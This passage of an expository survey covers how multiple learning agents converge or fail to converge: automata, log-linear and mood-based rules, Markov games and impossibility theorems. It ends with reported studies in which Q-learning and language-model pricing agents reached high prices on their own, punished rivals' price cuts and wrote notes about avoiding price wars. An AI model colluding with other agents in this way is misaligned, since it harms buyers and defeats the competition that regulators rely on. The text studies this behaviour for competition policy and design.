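*Perturbed Learning Automata in Potential Games* (Chasparis, Shamma and Rantzer, 2011) addresses a more basic failure, in which reward-inaction learners keep repeating a joint action that is not even an equilibrium. Suppose the step size in round k is about 1/k and a joint action earns every learner a reward of R. Each repetition multiplies a learner's probability of doing anything else by 1 − R/k, so after k rounds that probability is roughly proportional to 1/k^R. If R is above 1, these probabilities have a finite sum over all future rounds, so the learners have a positive chance of repeating the same joint action forever.

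To prevent this, Chasparis and colleagues make a learner occasionally choose at random when it is nearly certain to pick one action. In their example, the random choices begin when that action's probability passes 0.995 and become more frequent as it rises, reaching one round in a thousand when the learner is fully certain. The learner still needs to know only its own action and reward.

In shared-reward games, and in others with a suitable potential, learners with added exploration provably end up close to Nash equilibria with probability 1. Under further conditions, these equilibria are pure. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learners reach the best equilibrium. In one example, two learners earn 4 if both choose A, 3 if both choose B and 2 otherwise. The added exploration lets them escape from an outcome worth 2, but any pair that starts near the outcome worth 3 still moves towards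 it.

*Adaptive Learning with Artificial Barriers Yielding Nash Equilibria in General Games* similarly keeps every probability between a floor just above 0 and a ceiling just below 1. In games with two players and two actions, its learners approach a Nash equilibrium, even when the only equilibrium is mixed. If there are two pure equilibria, the learners may approach either.

### Log-linear learning

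Log-linear learning lets learners make moves that lower their own reward, but makes a move less likely the more reward it loses. In each round, one randomly chosen learner reconsiders its action while the others repeat theirs. It chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(r(a)/T), where r(a) is the reward that a would earn against the others' current actions. The temperature T controls how often the learner chooses lower-reward actions.

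When all three Goore learners are on B, the one that reconsiders can get 0.8 from B or 0.5 from A. At T = 0.2, it chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^1.5), or 18 per cent. At T = 0.05, that probability falls to 0.25 per cent.

The long-run share of time the learners spend in each joint action has a simple form. Let F(x) be the shared reward at joint action x, and let y be a joint action that differs from x in one learner's action.

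1. With n learners, the probability of moving from x to y in one round is (1/n) · e^(F(y)/T) / (e^(F(x)/T) + e^(F(y)/T)).
2. Multiplying this by e^(F(x)/T) gives an expression that stays the same when x and y change places.
3. If the team's time in each joint action is proportional to e^(F/T), moves from x to y are therefore as common as moves from y to x, and the proportions persist.

At T = 0.2, the best joint action has a weight of e^5, or about 148, and the joint action worth 0.8 has a weight of e^4, or about 55. The three joint actions with one B have a combined weight of 8, and the three with two Bs have a combined weight of 37. The weights total 248, so the team spends 148/248, or about 60 per cent, of its time at the best joint action.

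A lower temperature raises this share but also makes the team slower to leave the inferior mode. On its way out, the team has to pass through a joint action worth 0.2, which is 0.6 below its starting reward, so the waiting time grows in proportion to exp(0.6/T):

| Temperature T | Time at reward 1 | Time at reward 0.8 | exp(0.6/T) | Average rounds to go from 0.8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 22% | 20 | 63 |
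| 0.1 | 86% | 12% | 400 | 730 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% | 160,000 | 250,000 |

The designer can start with a high temperature and lower it gradually, but should keep it above roughly 0.6/ln k in round k to be sure that the team leaves the inferior mode. The temperature then takes about 160,000 rounds to reach 0.05, so the designer saves little time if the team begins at the inferior mode.

Each learner must know what its other actions would have earned, and the learners must take turns. This is easy to arrange in some applications. *Learning in Large-Scale Games and Cooperative Control* (Marden, 2007) uses the method, which it calls "spatial adaptive play", to complete a Sudoku puzzle, where anyone can check how well a number fits with its neighbours.

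The calculation also works for learners with different rewards if their game has an exact potential and F is that potential. But the team then favours the outcome with the highest potential, whether or not the designer prefers it. For example, robots rewarded with their own credited value would spend most of their time on the boxes.

### A random walk in the probabilities

*Learning the Global Maximum with Parameterized Learning Automata* (Thathachar and Phansalkar, 1995) describes learners that get a similar effect without taking turns. Each learner stores a number w that sets its probabilities, as a REINFORCE unit does. In every round it makes the usual change to w and then adds a small random number. An extra term pushes w back if it becomes very large, so the learner never becomes completely certain. Each learner needs to know only its own action and reward.

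If the step size b is small and the added number has standard deviation σ√b, the learners move much like a particle climbing a landscape whose height is the average reward, while random knocks push it about. In the long run, they spend time near each point in proportion to exp(2 × average reward/σ²). This is the log-linear formula with T = σ²/2, so a smaller σ again concentrates the team near the best outcome.

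The waiting time still grows exponentially as the noise gets smaller, but in the three-learner game the learners can cross with a smaller drop in reward. They can all become less certain together and cross at the saddle where each chooses B with probability 0.478, rather than pass through a joint action worth only 0.2. The average reward at the saddle is about 0.49, 0.31 below the inferior mode. At the equivalent of T = 0.05, exp(0.31/T) is about 500, compared with 160,000 for the route through that joint action. With b = 0.01, however, each unit of time takes 100 rounds, so the wait is still on the order of 50,000 rounds.

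### Trial and error

Marden's dissertation also covers a rule called safe experimentation. Each learner keeps a baseline action and the reward it received for that action. It usually repeats the baseline action but occasionally tries another. If the new reward is higher, the new action and reward become the baseline. Otherwise the learner returns to the baseline action.

Suppose the three Goore learners start with B as their baseline, and each tries A with a probability of 0.05. If only one or two try it in the same round, the reward falls and the baselines don't change. All three try it together with a probability of 0.05³, or once in 8,000 rounds on average. When they do, each receives 1 and adopts A as its baseline. They continue to experiment, so all three choose A in only 86 per cent of later rounds. Lowering the probability of experimenting to 0.01 raises this to 97 per cent, but the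 first joint switch then takes a million rounds on average.

Yongacoglu and colleagues report that safe experimentation leads to the best outcome with high probability in repeated shared-reward games. It works poorly with large groups and random rewards. If 20 learners all had to switch together, and each experimented with probability 0.05 per round, the switch would take about 10^26 rounds on average. When rewards are random, one lucky win can set a baseline higher than any action's average reward, and the learner then ignores real improvements.

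Marden, Young and Pao (2014), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, give each learner a "mood", which is either content or discontent. A content learner nearly always repeats its action. If its reward rises or falls, it usually becomes discontent and starts choosing at random. With rewards r between 0 and 1, a discontent learner becomes content again with probability ε^(1−r), where ε is a small number that the designer chooses.

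With ε = 0.01, this probability is 1 for a reward of 1, about 0.40 for 0.8, 0.10 for 0.5 and 0.025 for 0.2. A randomly searching team therefore stops at the best joint action several times as often as at the one worth 0.8. One content learner's experiment is enough to move the team out of the inferior mode, because the lower reward then makes most of the others discontent too. But a content learner experiments with probability ε raised to a power at least as large as the number of learners. With three learners, each experiments with a probability of at most one in a million per round, so the team waits about 330,000 rounds or more on average for the first experiment.

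As ε approaches zero, the team spends nearly all its time at joint actions that maximize the sum of the learners' rewards. The theorem requires that no group of learners be isolated from the influence of the rest. It doesn't require a shared reward, and the joint action the learners reach need not be a Nash equilibrium. The warehouse robots rewarded for their own results would come to favour the crate, with a total value of 0.9, although either robot could gain 0.05 by leaving it. If one did leave, the other's reward would fall to zero, and that robot would start searching, which would soon disturb the first robot's reward as well. This rule can therefore partly make up for badly chosen rewards, but only if those rewards add up to the designer's objective.

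*Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2012) uses four moods. The two additional moods, "watchful" and "hopeful", make a learner wait to see whether a change in its reward lasts before reacting. If a game has pure Nash equilibria and the learners affect one another in the way just described, this rule favours the equilibrium with the highest total reward. When the learners share a reward, that equilibrium is again the best joint action. Robots rewarded for their own results would end up on the boxes, because that is their only equilibrium. Both theorems describe long-run behaviour as experimentation becomes rare, so a stronger guarantee again takes longer to achieve.

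The rules compare as follows for a team with a shared reward:

| Rule | What each learner needs | Where it leads | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsetlin automata with large memory | Own wins and losses | Usually the best outcome | Waiting time grows exponentially with memory |
| Pursuit with own averages | Own actions and rewards | Possibly an inferior mode | Averages depend on what the others are doing |
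| Pursuit with joint averages | Everyone's actions | Best outcome | Number of joint actions |
| Highest reward on record | Own actions and rewards | Best outcome | Fails with random rewards |
| Perturbed automata | Own actions and rewards | Near an equilibrium | No preference for the best |
| Log-linear learning | Rewards of actions not taken | Best outcome most of the time | Waiting time grows exponentially as T falls |
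| Random walk | Own actions and rewards | Near the best outcome most of the time | Waiting time grows exponentially as the knocks shrink |
| Safe experimentation | Own actions and rewards | Best outcome most of the time | Joint switches are rare, and random rewards mislead it |
| Moods | Own actions and rewards | Best outcome most of the time | Experiments become very rare in large groups |

### When actions change the situation

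In many problems, an action affects later rewards as well as the current one. A Markov game models this with a set of states. In each state, the learners' joint action earns them rewards and determines the probability of each possible next state. In a team Markov game, all learners have the same expected rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* (Wang and Sandholm, 2002) presented the first algorithm proven to converge with probability 1 to an optimal equilibrium in every team Markov game. Each learner observes the state and everyone's actions.

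One of their examples is a single-state game with three players and three actions each. The players get 10 if they all choose the same action, 5 if they all choose different ones and −20 otherwise. The game therefore has three optimal equilibria and six inferior ones. If any one player switches actions at an inferior equilibrium, the payoff falls by 25 points.

The algorithm removes these traps in three steps:

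1. Each learner estimates the long-run value of every joint action in every state.
2. It replaces the estimates with a "virtual game" that pays 1 for any joint action whose estimated value is close enough to the best, and 0 for all others.
3. It samples some recent joint actions from its memory and chooses its best reply in the virtual game. Once the samples show the others playing their parts in an optimal joint action, it keeps to its own part.

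In the virtual version of the example, three players who choose different actions earn 0. One player can copy another and still earn 0, and the third can then join them for a payoff of 1.

The learners may receive separate noisy rewards, so their estimates for two equally good joint actions are rarely equal. The second step therefore accepts any value within a margin of the best. This margin must shrink to zero, but more slowly than the errors in the estimates, or a learner might wrongly exclude an optimal joint action. Wang and Sandholm give a schedule that satisfies this condition, but they don't bound how long convergence takes.

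Yongacoglu and colleagues removed the need to observe other learners' actions. Each learner observes only the state, its own actions and its own costs, which it tries to keep low. The learners hold their policies (their choice of action for every state) nearly fixed during long phases. Each learner's surroundings therefore stay stable long enough for ordinary Q-learning to measure how well the learner's policy works.

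At the end of a phase, the learner compares its cost with the lowest cost from a limited number of recent phases. It rarely tries a random policy if its cost is about as low, but does so much more often if its cost is higher. The comparison leaves out older phases because a measurement error can make a cost look unusually low, and the learner would otherwise keep comparing against a cost that no policy could reach.

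Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings and long enough phases, the long-run probability of the best joint policy can be as close to 1 as the designer likes. An earlier method by Arslan and Yüksel guaranteed only an equilibrium. If the designer knows a cost that separates the best joint policies from all others, the learners can use it as a fixed target and settle on a best joint policy with probability 1.

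The test of the method was a game with two learners, two states and two actions. In the high-penalty state, the learners could take a penalty of 10 and probably stay there, or they could coordinate, which carried a penalty of 13 but moved them to the low-penalty state with a probability of 0.95. The best policy was to coordinate, but the game also had three inferior equilibria.

In one version, a learner that missed its target always chose a new policy at random. Each learner has four policies, so two such learners find the best joint policy in one phase out of 16. If learners that meet their target try a random policy with probability γ, a formula for an idealized version of the method puts the share of phases at the best joint policy at no less than 0.0625/(2γ + 0.0625). The simulation came close to it:

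| γ | Minimum in the idealized version | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 38% | 43% |
| 0.01 | 76% | 78% |
| 0.005 | 86% | 86% |
| 0.001 | 97% | 95% |

Each phase lasted 5,000 rounds, so even in this small example, finding the best joint policy at random takes 80,000 rounds on average. With ten states instead of two, each learner would have 1,024 policies, and the same search would take about 5 billion rounds. Choosing best replies instead of random policies may shorten the search, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

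Learners can reach an equilibrium much faster if it doesn't have to be the best one. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) studies Markov games that have a potential function for changes of policy. It proves that if each learner follows the slope of its own long-run reward, the group gets close to an equilibrium in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the accuracy required. Team Markov games belong to this class, but the learners may reach an inferior equilibrium.

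A team may also face other teams that are learning at the same time. *Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games* (2024) aims for an equilibrium in which no team could gain even if all its members changed their strategies together. This rules out a team being stuck at an inferior joint strategy, which an ordinary Nash equilibrium allows. The analysis accounts for opponents whose strategies keep changing, but the evidence of convergence in games with several states is numerical.

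## What happens when the learners' rewards conflict?

Learners that share a reward keep increasing the same potential function, so they can't cycle. When rewards conflict, there may be no function that all the learners increase. Such learners may never settle, and if they do, the outcome may be bad for all of them. Sometimes the designer wants the conflict, as when sellers compete on price, and then the danger is that the learners find a way to avoid it.

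### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the simplest game without a potential. Robot A gets 1 if both robots choose the same action, B gets 1 if they choose differently, and the loser gets 0. Let x and y be the probabilities that A and B go to the crate. A then averages y from the crate and 1 − y from the boxes, while B averages 1 − x from the crate and x from the boxes. The reward-inaction equation becomes

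dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

A moves towards the crate whenever B is there more than half the time, and B moves away from it whenever A is there more than half the time. The only equilibrium is for both to choose the crate half the time. We can check whether they reach this equilibrium using K = x(1 − x)y(1 − y).

1. The logarithm of x(1 − x) changes at the rate (1 − 2x)(2y − 1).
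2. The logarithm of y(1 − y) changes at the rate (1 − 2y)(1 − 2x), which is the same amount with the opposite sign.
3. The two changes cancel, so K stays constant.

The points with a given value of K form a closed loop around even odds, and the robots follow that loop forever. A small loop takes about 12.6 units of time, or 1,260 rounds at b = 0.01. Over a full loop, each of the four joint actions comes up a quarter of the time and each robot wins half the rounds, as they would at the equilibrium.

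Real learners move in steps, so they drift off the loop. Exactly one robot wins each round, and only the winner changes its probabilities. Averaged over the four joint actions, K is multiplied by exactly 1 − b² each round. With b = 0.01, the average K falls by 63 per cent over 10,000 rounds, or about eight small loops. K can be close to zero only if at least one robot is almost certain to choose one particular action, so the pair spirals outwards, away from the equilibrium.

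The outcome at the edge depends on the loser's reward. Suppose A nearly always goes to the crate and B nearly always carries boxes. B keeps winning and becomes more certain to choose the boxes, but A's rewards are zero, so its probabilities don't change. Eventually A tries the boxes, wins, and shifts to carrying them. By then B is so certain to choose the boxes that it takes far longer to try the crate than A took to try the boxes, and the standstills keep getting longer.

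If the loser gets even a small reward, such as 0.1, losing also reinforces the loser's action. With probability 1, the robots eventually lock into one joint action, and one of them loses every round from then on. This happens because some joint action always has at least a one-in-four chance of being played, and once played, it has at least a fixed positive chance of repeating forever. The theorem of Sastry and colleagues still holds, since it covers only a fixed stretch of time as b shrinks.

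The replicator equation is therefore a poor guide to the long-run behavior of a rule with a fixed step size. In *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025) compare three other step-by-step models that have this equation as their limit. They find that the models can behave very differently, even in symmetric two-player games with two actions.

### The prisoner's dilemma

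Learners can settle even when their rewards conflict. When each warehouse robot receives its own credited value, the robots are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by carrying boxes whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both went to the crate. If B goes to the crate with probability y, A averages 0.3 + 0.2y from the boxes and 0.45y from the crate. A's average is therefore higher with the boxes by 0.3 − 0.25y, which is at least 0.05.

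On the smooth path, the probability of going to the crate therefore falls from any starting point below 1. Two robots that start at 95 per cent reach 5 per cent after about 43 units of time, or 4,300 rounds at b = 0.01. The fall to 50 per cent takes 31 of those units, because carrying boxes earns only slightly more reward while the other robot is usually at the crate. Once both carry boxes, the learning is stable and small deviations shrink quickly, but each robot gets a reward of 0.3 instead of 0.45.

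### Learners that know only their own payoffs

A better learning rule might stop the circling in matching pennies, but Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) prove in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no rule in a broad class leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. These rules are "uncoupled", meaning that a learner's adjustment doesn't depend on the other learners' payoff functions. The adjustment may depend on the learner's own payoff function and on everyone's current strategies, so these learners can know much more than an automaton does. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time and requires small deviations from the equilibrium to die out exponentially. It applies whether or not the learners try to increase their rewards.

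One example in "When Many Locally Rewarded Learners Pursue the Designer's Objective" has three players in a ring. Each has two actions and gets about 1 for choosing a different action from the next player and 0 for choosing the same one. If all the payoffs for differing are exactly 1, the only equilibrium is for every player to choose each action with probability 1/2.

1. Change player 3's payoff for one way of differing from player 1. The equilibrium now requires player 1 to choose at slightly different odds, so that player 3 stays indifferent. Players 2 and 3 stay at even odds.
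2. A rule that converges in the new game must leave player 1 at rest there.
3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave it at rest at that point in the original game.
4. The same holds for every small change of this kind. Near the original equilibrium, player 1 therefore has no tendency to correct its own odds while the others play at even odds, and the same argument applies to players 2 and 3.
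5. As at the mixed resting points of the Goore game, the matrix describing small movements then has zeros on its diagonal, so its growth rates can't all be negative, as stable convergence would require.

The proof uses only games very close to the original one, each with a single equilibrium, so the difficulty doesn't come from having to choose between equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can still converge in some special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games, where a player's own payoffs also give information about the other's. Matching pennies is zero-sum once we subtract a constant from the payoffs, so a different rule could converge there.

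### What memory and random search recover

The 2003 theorem doesn't cover learners that move at random. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, let learners observe everyone's actions and choose randomly, while still knowing only their own payoffs. They show that remembering the last round isn't enough to guarantee reaching a pure equilibrium wherever one exists, but that remembering the last two rounds is. Each learner follows this rule:

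- If everyone repeated their actions in the last two rounds, and the learner's own action was a best reply to the others, it plays that action again.
- Otherwise, it chooses at random.

The repetition signals all the learners to check their own actions at the same time. If the joint action is an equilibrium, no learner changes its action again. If not, at least one learner goes back to searching.

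This rule finds an equilibrium slowly. Ten learners with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, and if only one is an equilibrium, the learners have to choose it twice in a row by chance, which takes about a million rounds. The rule is also no more likely to reach a good equilibrium than a bad one. Two warehouse robots with the shared reward would end up on the boxes half the time, whereas under the smooth reward-inaction equation they would end up there from about 11 per cent of random starting points.

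Mixed equilibria are harder to reach. With a long enough record of past rounds, learners can make their long-run frequencies of play approach an approximate equilibrium. But no rule that uses only a fixed number of recent rounds can guarantee, in every game, that their round-by-round probabilities will also approach one. Hart and Mas-Colell show that a finite memory is enough if the learner can update it freely, because the learner can store the result of a successful search and stop updating. They expect that learners that observe only their own rewards, as automata do, would have to keep experimenting even at an equilibrium. Such learners could be near an equilibrium most of the time but couldn't stay there permanently.

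### Games that defeat fully informed learners

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) drops the condition that learners know only their own payoffs. It considers all continuous, deterministic rules that stay fixed at every Nash equilibrium, including rules that use the whole payoff table, and proves that in at least one game none of them converges. Convergence here means that some function decreases along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of them.

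The game has two players with three actions each, and its equilibria form a closed loop. If every path led to the loop and a function fell along each path, the region where the function is small would be a narrow band around the loop, with a hole in the middle. But that region would also need to have the same basic shape as the set of all possible strategies, which has no hole, so no such function can exist.

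This definition of convergence matters because some rules do lead every path in this game to an equilibrium, though without such a function (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026, *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*).

The game is also degenerate, meaning that its payoffs contain exact coincidences that almost any small change would destroy. Milionis and colleagues show that every nondegenerate game has a convergent rule, which moves the players straight towards one chosen equilibrium and slows down as their possible gains from changing strategies shrink. But the rule requires finding that equilibrium first, and no known method can do that efficiently in general.

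Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this obstacle is unavoidable. They prove that three families of convergent rules would be hard to compute, unless widely held beliefs about computational complexity are wrong, but they do not prove the general case.

The problem also remains if we accept an approximate equilibrium, where no learner could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) extends the impossibility to a range of games, rather than one isolated case, if the learners must come to rest at exactly these approximate equilibria. The paper calculates that the small amount can be as high as about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. Random rules again avoid this impossibility, since a learner that keeps jumping to random strategies will eventually land near an equilibrium, though it may take exponentially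 long.

### When only the averages settle

Learners that never reach a Nash equilibrium can still behave predictably on average. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action at random and tells each player its own part, and no player can gain by doing something else after hearing it. A traffic light at a crossing works like this. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player must decide whether to obey before hearing the instruction, and no player can gain by choosing one fixed action instead.

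The record of the learners' past joint actions can serve as the distribution, so they don't need an actual mediator. Flokas and colleagues state the standard result that the frequencies of play under no-regret learning converge to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell note that some uncoupled rules reach correlated equilibria. Reward-inaction learners have no such guarantee. For example, a robot locked into losing at matching pennies gets 0.1 a round when the other action would earn it 1.

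The two kinds of equilibrium can differ a lot. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them nothing. Each round, one customer buys from the cheaper shop, or picks a shop at random if the prices are equal, with an equal chance of choosing either. The shops always post the same price, which is 4 in a quarter of rounds, 2 in another quarter and 1 in the remaining half. Each shop earns 1 a round on average. A shop that always charged just under 4 would sell only in the rounds when the other charged 4, so it would earn just under 1 a round on average. It would also earn just under 1 if it always charged just under 2, or always charged just under 1.

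Neither shop could therefore have earned more by charging one fixed price in every round, even though the average price is 2 and the cost is zero. But a shop could raise its income by almost half, from 1 to just under 1.5 a round, by charging slightly less each time it was about to charge 4. The prices are therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a similar market with discrete prices, a seller in any correlated equilibrium earns no more than the margin from one price step. A designer who wants low prices therefore needs sellers without "swap regret", meaning that no seller could have earned more by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price.

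### Memory adds new equilibria

Learners that remember past rounds can also reward and punish each other. In the robots' prisoner's dilemma, suppose each robot goes to the crate as long as both have always done so, and otherwise carries boxes forever. A robot that keeps cooperating gets 0.45 every round. One that defects gets 0.5 once and 0.3 from then on. If a reward one round later is worth δ times as much as a reward now, cooperating pays when

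0.45 ≥ 0.5(1 − δ) + 0.3δ,

which means when δ is at least 0.25.

The better outcome is now an equilibrium, but always carrying boxes remains one. Classical theory shows that repeated games can have many such equilibria, but as Bichler and colleagues stress, it doesn't show which one a particular learning process will reach.

Cooperation helps the warehouse's designer, but it can hurt a market regulator who wants low prices, because the regulator relies on sellers being tempted to undercut each other.

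### Pricing algorithms that learned to punish

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learners would find such strategies by themselves. In the basic market, two simulated sellers offered similar products and repeatedly chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of a single round) to just above the monopoly price. Each seller remembered both prices from the previous round, which gave 225 possible situations and 3,375 combinations of situation and price.

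The sellers used Q-learning, like Claus and Boutilier's learners, but the sellers' estimates also included the discounted value of the best price in the next situation. In round t, a seller chose a price at random with probability e^(−βt), so exploration gradually faded. The sellers couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate. They measured profit on a scale where 0 per cent is the competitive level and 100 per cent is the monopoly level. Average profits ended between 70 and 90 per cent. They then studied one combination in detail and varied the market:

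| Market | Average profit on this scale |
|---|---|
| Two sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, moderately random demand | 80% |
| Two sellers, more random demand | 70% |
| A seller that enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| Two sellers, future profits discounted heavily (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

High prices alone don't prove that the sellers had learned to cooperate, so Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single round after learning had finished. The other seller cut its own price in the next round, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, this response made the original price cut unprofitable. Sellers with no memory couldn't punish price cuts, and they priced close to the competitive level.

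### Learning time and exploration

The sellers learned slowly. In the middle of the parameter range, they needed 850,000 rounds on average, or about 19 months at one price change a minute. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices began to rise much earlier, and that they deliberately chose slow learners and let them explore widely. They accept that the time scale is an open issue.

Another objection is that the high prices could result from poor learning. The sellers settled only once exploration had almost stopped. Under the formula, they chose at random only about once in 5,000 rounds by round 850,000. Waltman and Kaymak had earlier found that Q-learners in a related game restricted output even when they had no memory and so couldn't punish each other.

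In Calvano and colleagues' market, the punishments and the low prices when sellers had no memory are good evidence against this explanation. In the sessions they studied in detail, a seller's strategy earned on average only 0.2 per cent less than the best reply to its rival, and about half the sessions ended in an exact equilibrium. In a separate article on competition policy, Calvano and colleagues say that algorithmic collusion is a real risk, but that its seriousness is still hard to assess.

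The result doesn't extend to all learners or markets. Bichler and colleagues cite later studies in which high prices depended on exploration, the algorithms' settings, the structure of the market and whether the sellers used the same algorithm. In their own experiments, two sellers offered identical goods and the cheaper one took the whole market. Of all 28 pairings of seven standard learning rules, each run for 10 million rounds, 25 ended at competitive prices.

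The clearest exception was UCB, a rule that favours options whose payoffs are still uncertain. When both sellers used it, prices stayed 93 per cent of the way from cost to the ceiling.

Competition also took a long time to develop. Pairs that learned only from their own profits needed a median of 600,000 rounds to reach competitive prices, while pairs that could work out what every other price would have earned needed fewer than 10,000. So objections about learning time apply to reassuring results as well as worrying ones.

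### Language models as sellers

Language models can adapt much faster. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes how Fish and colleagues set out to test whether sellers run by language models would reach high prices without instructions to do so. Bichler and colleagues repeated that kind of experiment and compared two ways of using the models:

- With raw histories, the model saw past prices, including its rival's, and chose a new price every round.
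- With summaries, it saw a digest of its own results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, chose a set of probabilities from which the system drew its prices.

When both sellers received raw histories and sold similar products, prices came close to the level that maximizes joint profit. Prices for identical products were lower, but still well above cost. When both sellers received summaries, prices for identical products fell to near the competitive level.

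Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time in the market with similar products. Asking for probabilities instead of a price made little difference. Hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history lowered prices the most, but the researchers ran each version only five times and the results varied widely.

Sellers have a reason to adopt either system. Over 2,000 rounds, a model with summaries took 71 to 72 per cent of total profits against four standard learners, mostly by undercutting them while they were still exploring. A well-informed opponent can reverse this advantage. In one 300-round run, a learner that could calculate what every price would have earned took 71 per cent of total profits against a model with raw histories.

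In some mixed markets, prices stayed above cost without settling. A model with raw histories set a high price, and a model that saw only its own results learned to sell just below it. The first model then occasionally dropped its price to win some customers before raising it again.

The models' written notes give some idea of how they chose prices. When the models were given raw histories, 94 per cent of the notes mentioned themes such as avoiding a price war or setting a high price for the rival to follow, compared with 34 per cent when they were given summaries. Such notes may not reflect how a model decides, so Bichler and colleagues checked them against its behaviour. They advise competition authorities to examine not only the model and its instructions but also how a seller uses it, including what information the seller gives it.

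## What do these results say about goals that emerge in composite AI systems?

Pricing algorithms that punish each other's price cuts seem to share the goal of keeping prices high, although each learned only from its own profits. A composite system's behaviour results from several separately rewarded learning parts, and it is not obvious when such a system has a goal of its own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has a goal if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it will do whatever serves that goal. The prediction should hold from new starting points and after someone disturbs the system or blocks its usual route.

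### The potential as the system's goal

The theory offers one strong candidate. Where a potential function exists, reward-inaction learners with small steps climb it, whatever the designer wanted. In the district game, with each swindler keeping his own takings, we can calculate the potential as in the timber game, by adding up what each swindler would get on arrival. Two swindlers in the rich district add 100 + 50 roubles to it, and each swindler alone in a poor district adds 40. If everyone outside the rich district has a poor one to himself, the figures are:

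| Swindlers in the rich district | Potential | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 460 | **460** |
| 2 | **470** | 420 |
| 3 | 463 | 380 |
| 4 | 448 | 340 |

The group moves towards having two swindlers in the rich district, whether it starts with fewer or more. Going from one to two raises the potential by 10 roubles but lowers total earnings by 40. Anyone who assumed that the group pursues its total earnings would predict the wrong outcome.

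The potential does well on Dennett's test. All 898,128,000 of the game's equilibria have a potential of 470, so we can predict the result without knowing which two swindlers will share the rich district. If one of them is removed, he or another swindler will take the empty place. With log-linear learning, we can also use the potential to predict how the group divides its time. At a temperature of 10 roubles, the group spends about three times as long at the equilibria as at the best outcomes.

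The potential and the designer's objective can also be hard to tell apart. If four swindlers start in the rich district, the potential and total earnings both rise as two of them leave. An observer who saw only crowded starts would see total earnings rise every time and might well conclude that the group was pursuing them. The difference shows when the group starts with one swindler or none in the rich district, because total earnings then fall from 460 to 420 when the second one moves in.

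### Where this reading stops

A potential gives the direction of learning but doesn't always determine where learning ends. In the three-learner Goore game, the potential is the shared reward, yet learners that start at even odds end up with a reward of 0.8 instead of 1. Someone who inferred the group's goal from where it settled would get it wrong, even though the group had been increasing the shared reward throughout.

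Learning also produces the climbing, so the climbing can end when learning does. Suppose the authorities close one of the occupied poor districts. The swindler there now earns nothing, and the potential falls from 470 to 430. If he is still learning and sometimes experiments, he will find one of the four empty poor districts, and the potential will return to 470. If learning has stopped, he keeps going to the closed district and has no tendency to restore the potential, even though his habits came from climbing it.

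Many games have no potential. We can check a game between two robots by following a loop of four switches and adding up what each switch gains for the robot that makes it. If a potential exists, the gains must sum to zero. For warehouse robots rewarded with their own credited value, starting with both at the crate, the gains are 0.05, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.05, which sum to zero. In matching pennies, each of the four switches can gain 1, so the sum is 4 and the game has no potential.

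For two robots with two actions each, this condition is a single equation, and random rewards would almost never satisfy it. But a group can also have a consistent direction under a weaker condition, that no loop consists entirely of improving switches. We can then rank the joint actions so that every improving switch leads to a higher rank. Random rewards break the weaker condition in one case out of eight, because each of the four switches is equally likely to be an improvement in either direction, and 2 of the 16 possible patterns form a loop. Larger games contain many more loops, so there are many more ways for the ranking to fail.

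Competition between language-model agents could easily produce such a game. When a router rewards only the agent whose answer it picks, each agent climbs its own expected reward, as Ben-Gal and Tong showed. There may be no single function that all the agents climb.

### From automata to language models

Even where the training game has a potential, language-model agents differ from automata in ways that affect what the potential predicts. One difference is that the agents are often copies with the same weights, so an update based on one copy's experience changes them all. The potential still applies if each copy follows the slope of its own reward. That slope equals the slope of the potential with respect to the copy's own behaviour, so the copies' updates add up to the slope of the potential for a change that all of them make together.

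The copies therefore raise the potential, but only among strategies that they can all use at once. Suppose ten swindlers must share one set of probabilities and have nothing to tell them apart. If they are each rewarded for their own takings, each goes to the rich district about 31 per cent of the time, and together they average about 311 roubles. If they are all rewarded for the total, the figures are 16 per cent and 330 roubles. Both totals are far below the 420 roubles that separate learners earn at equilibrium, because the copies often end up in the same poor district. Giving each copy a different name or role in its instructions would let the copies behave differently despite having the same weights.

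Memory is a bigger problem for the reading based on the potential. Warehouse robots that each receive their own credited value and remember past rounds can keep each other at the crate by threatening punishment, even though that joint action has the lowest potential. The potential of a single round can't predict this, because the robots are choosing strategies for a whole series of rounds.

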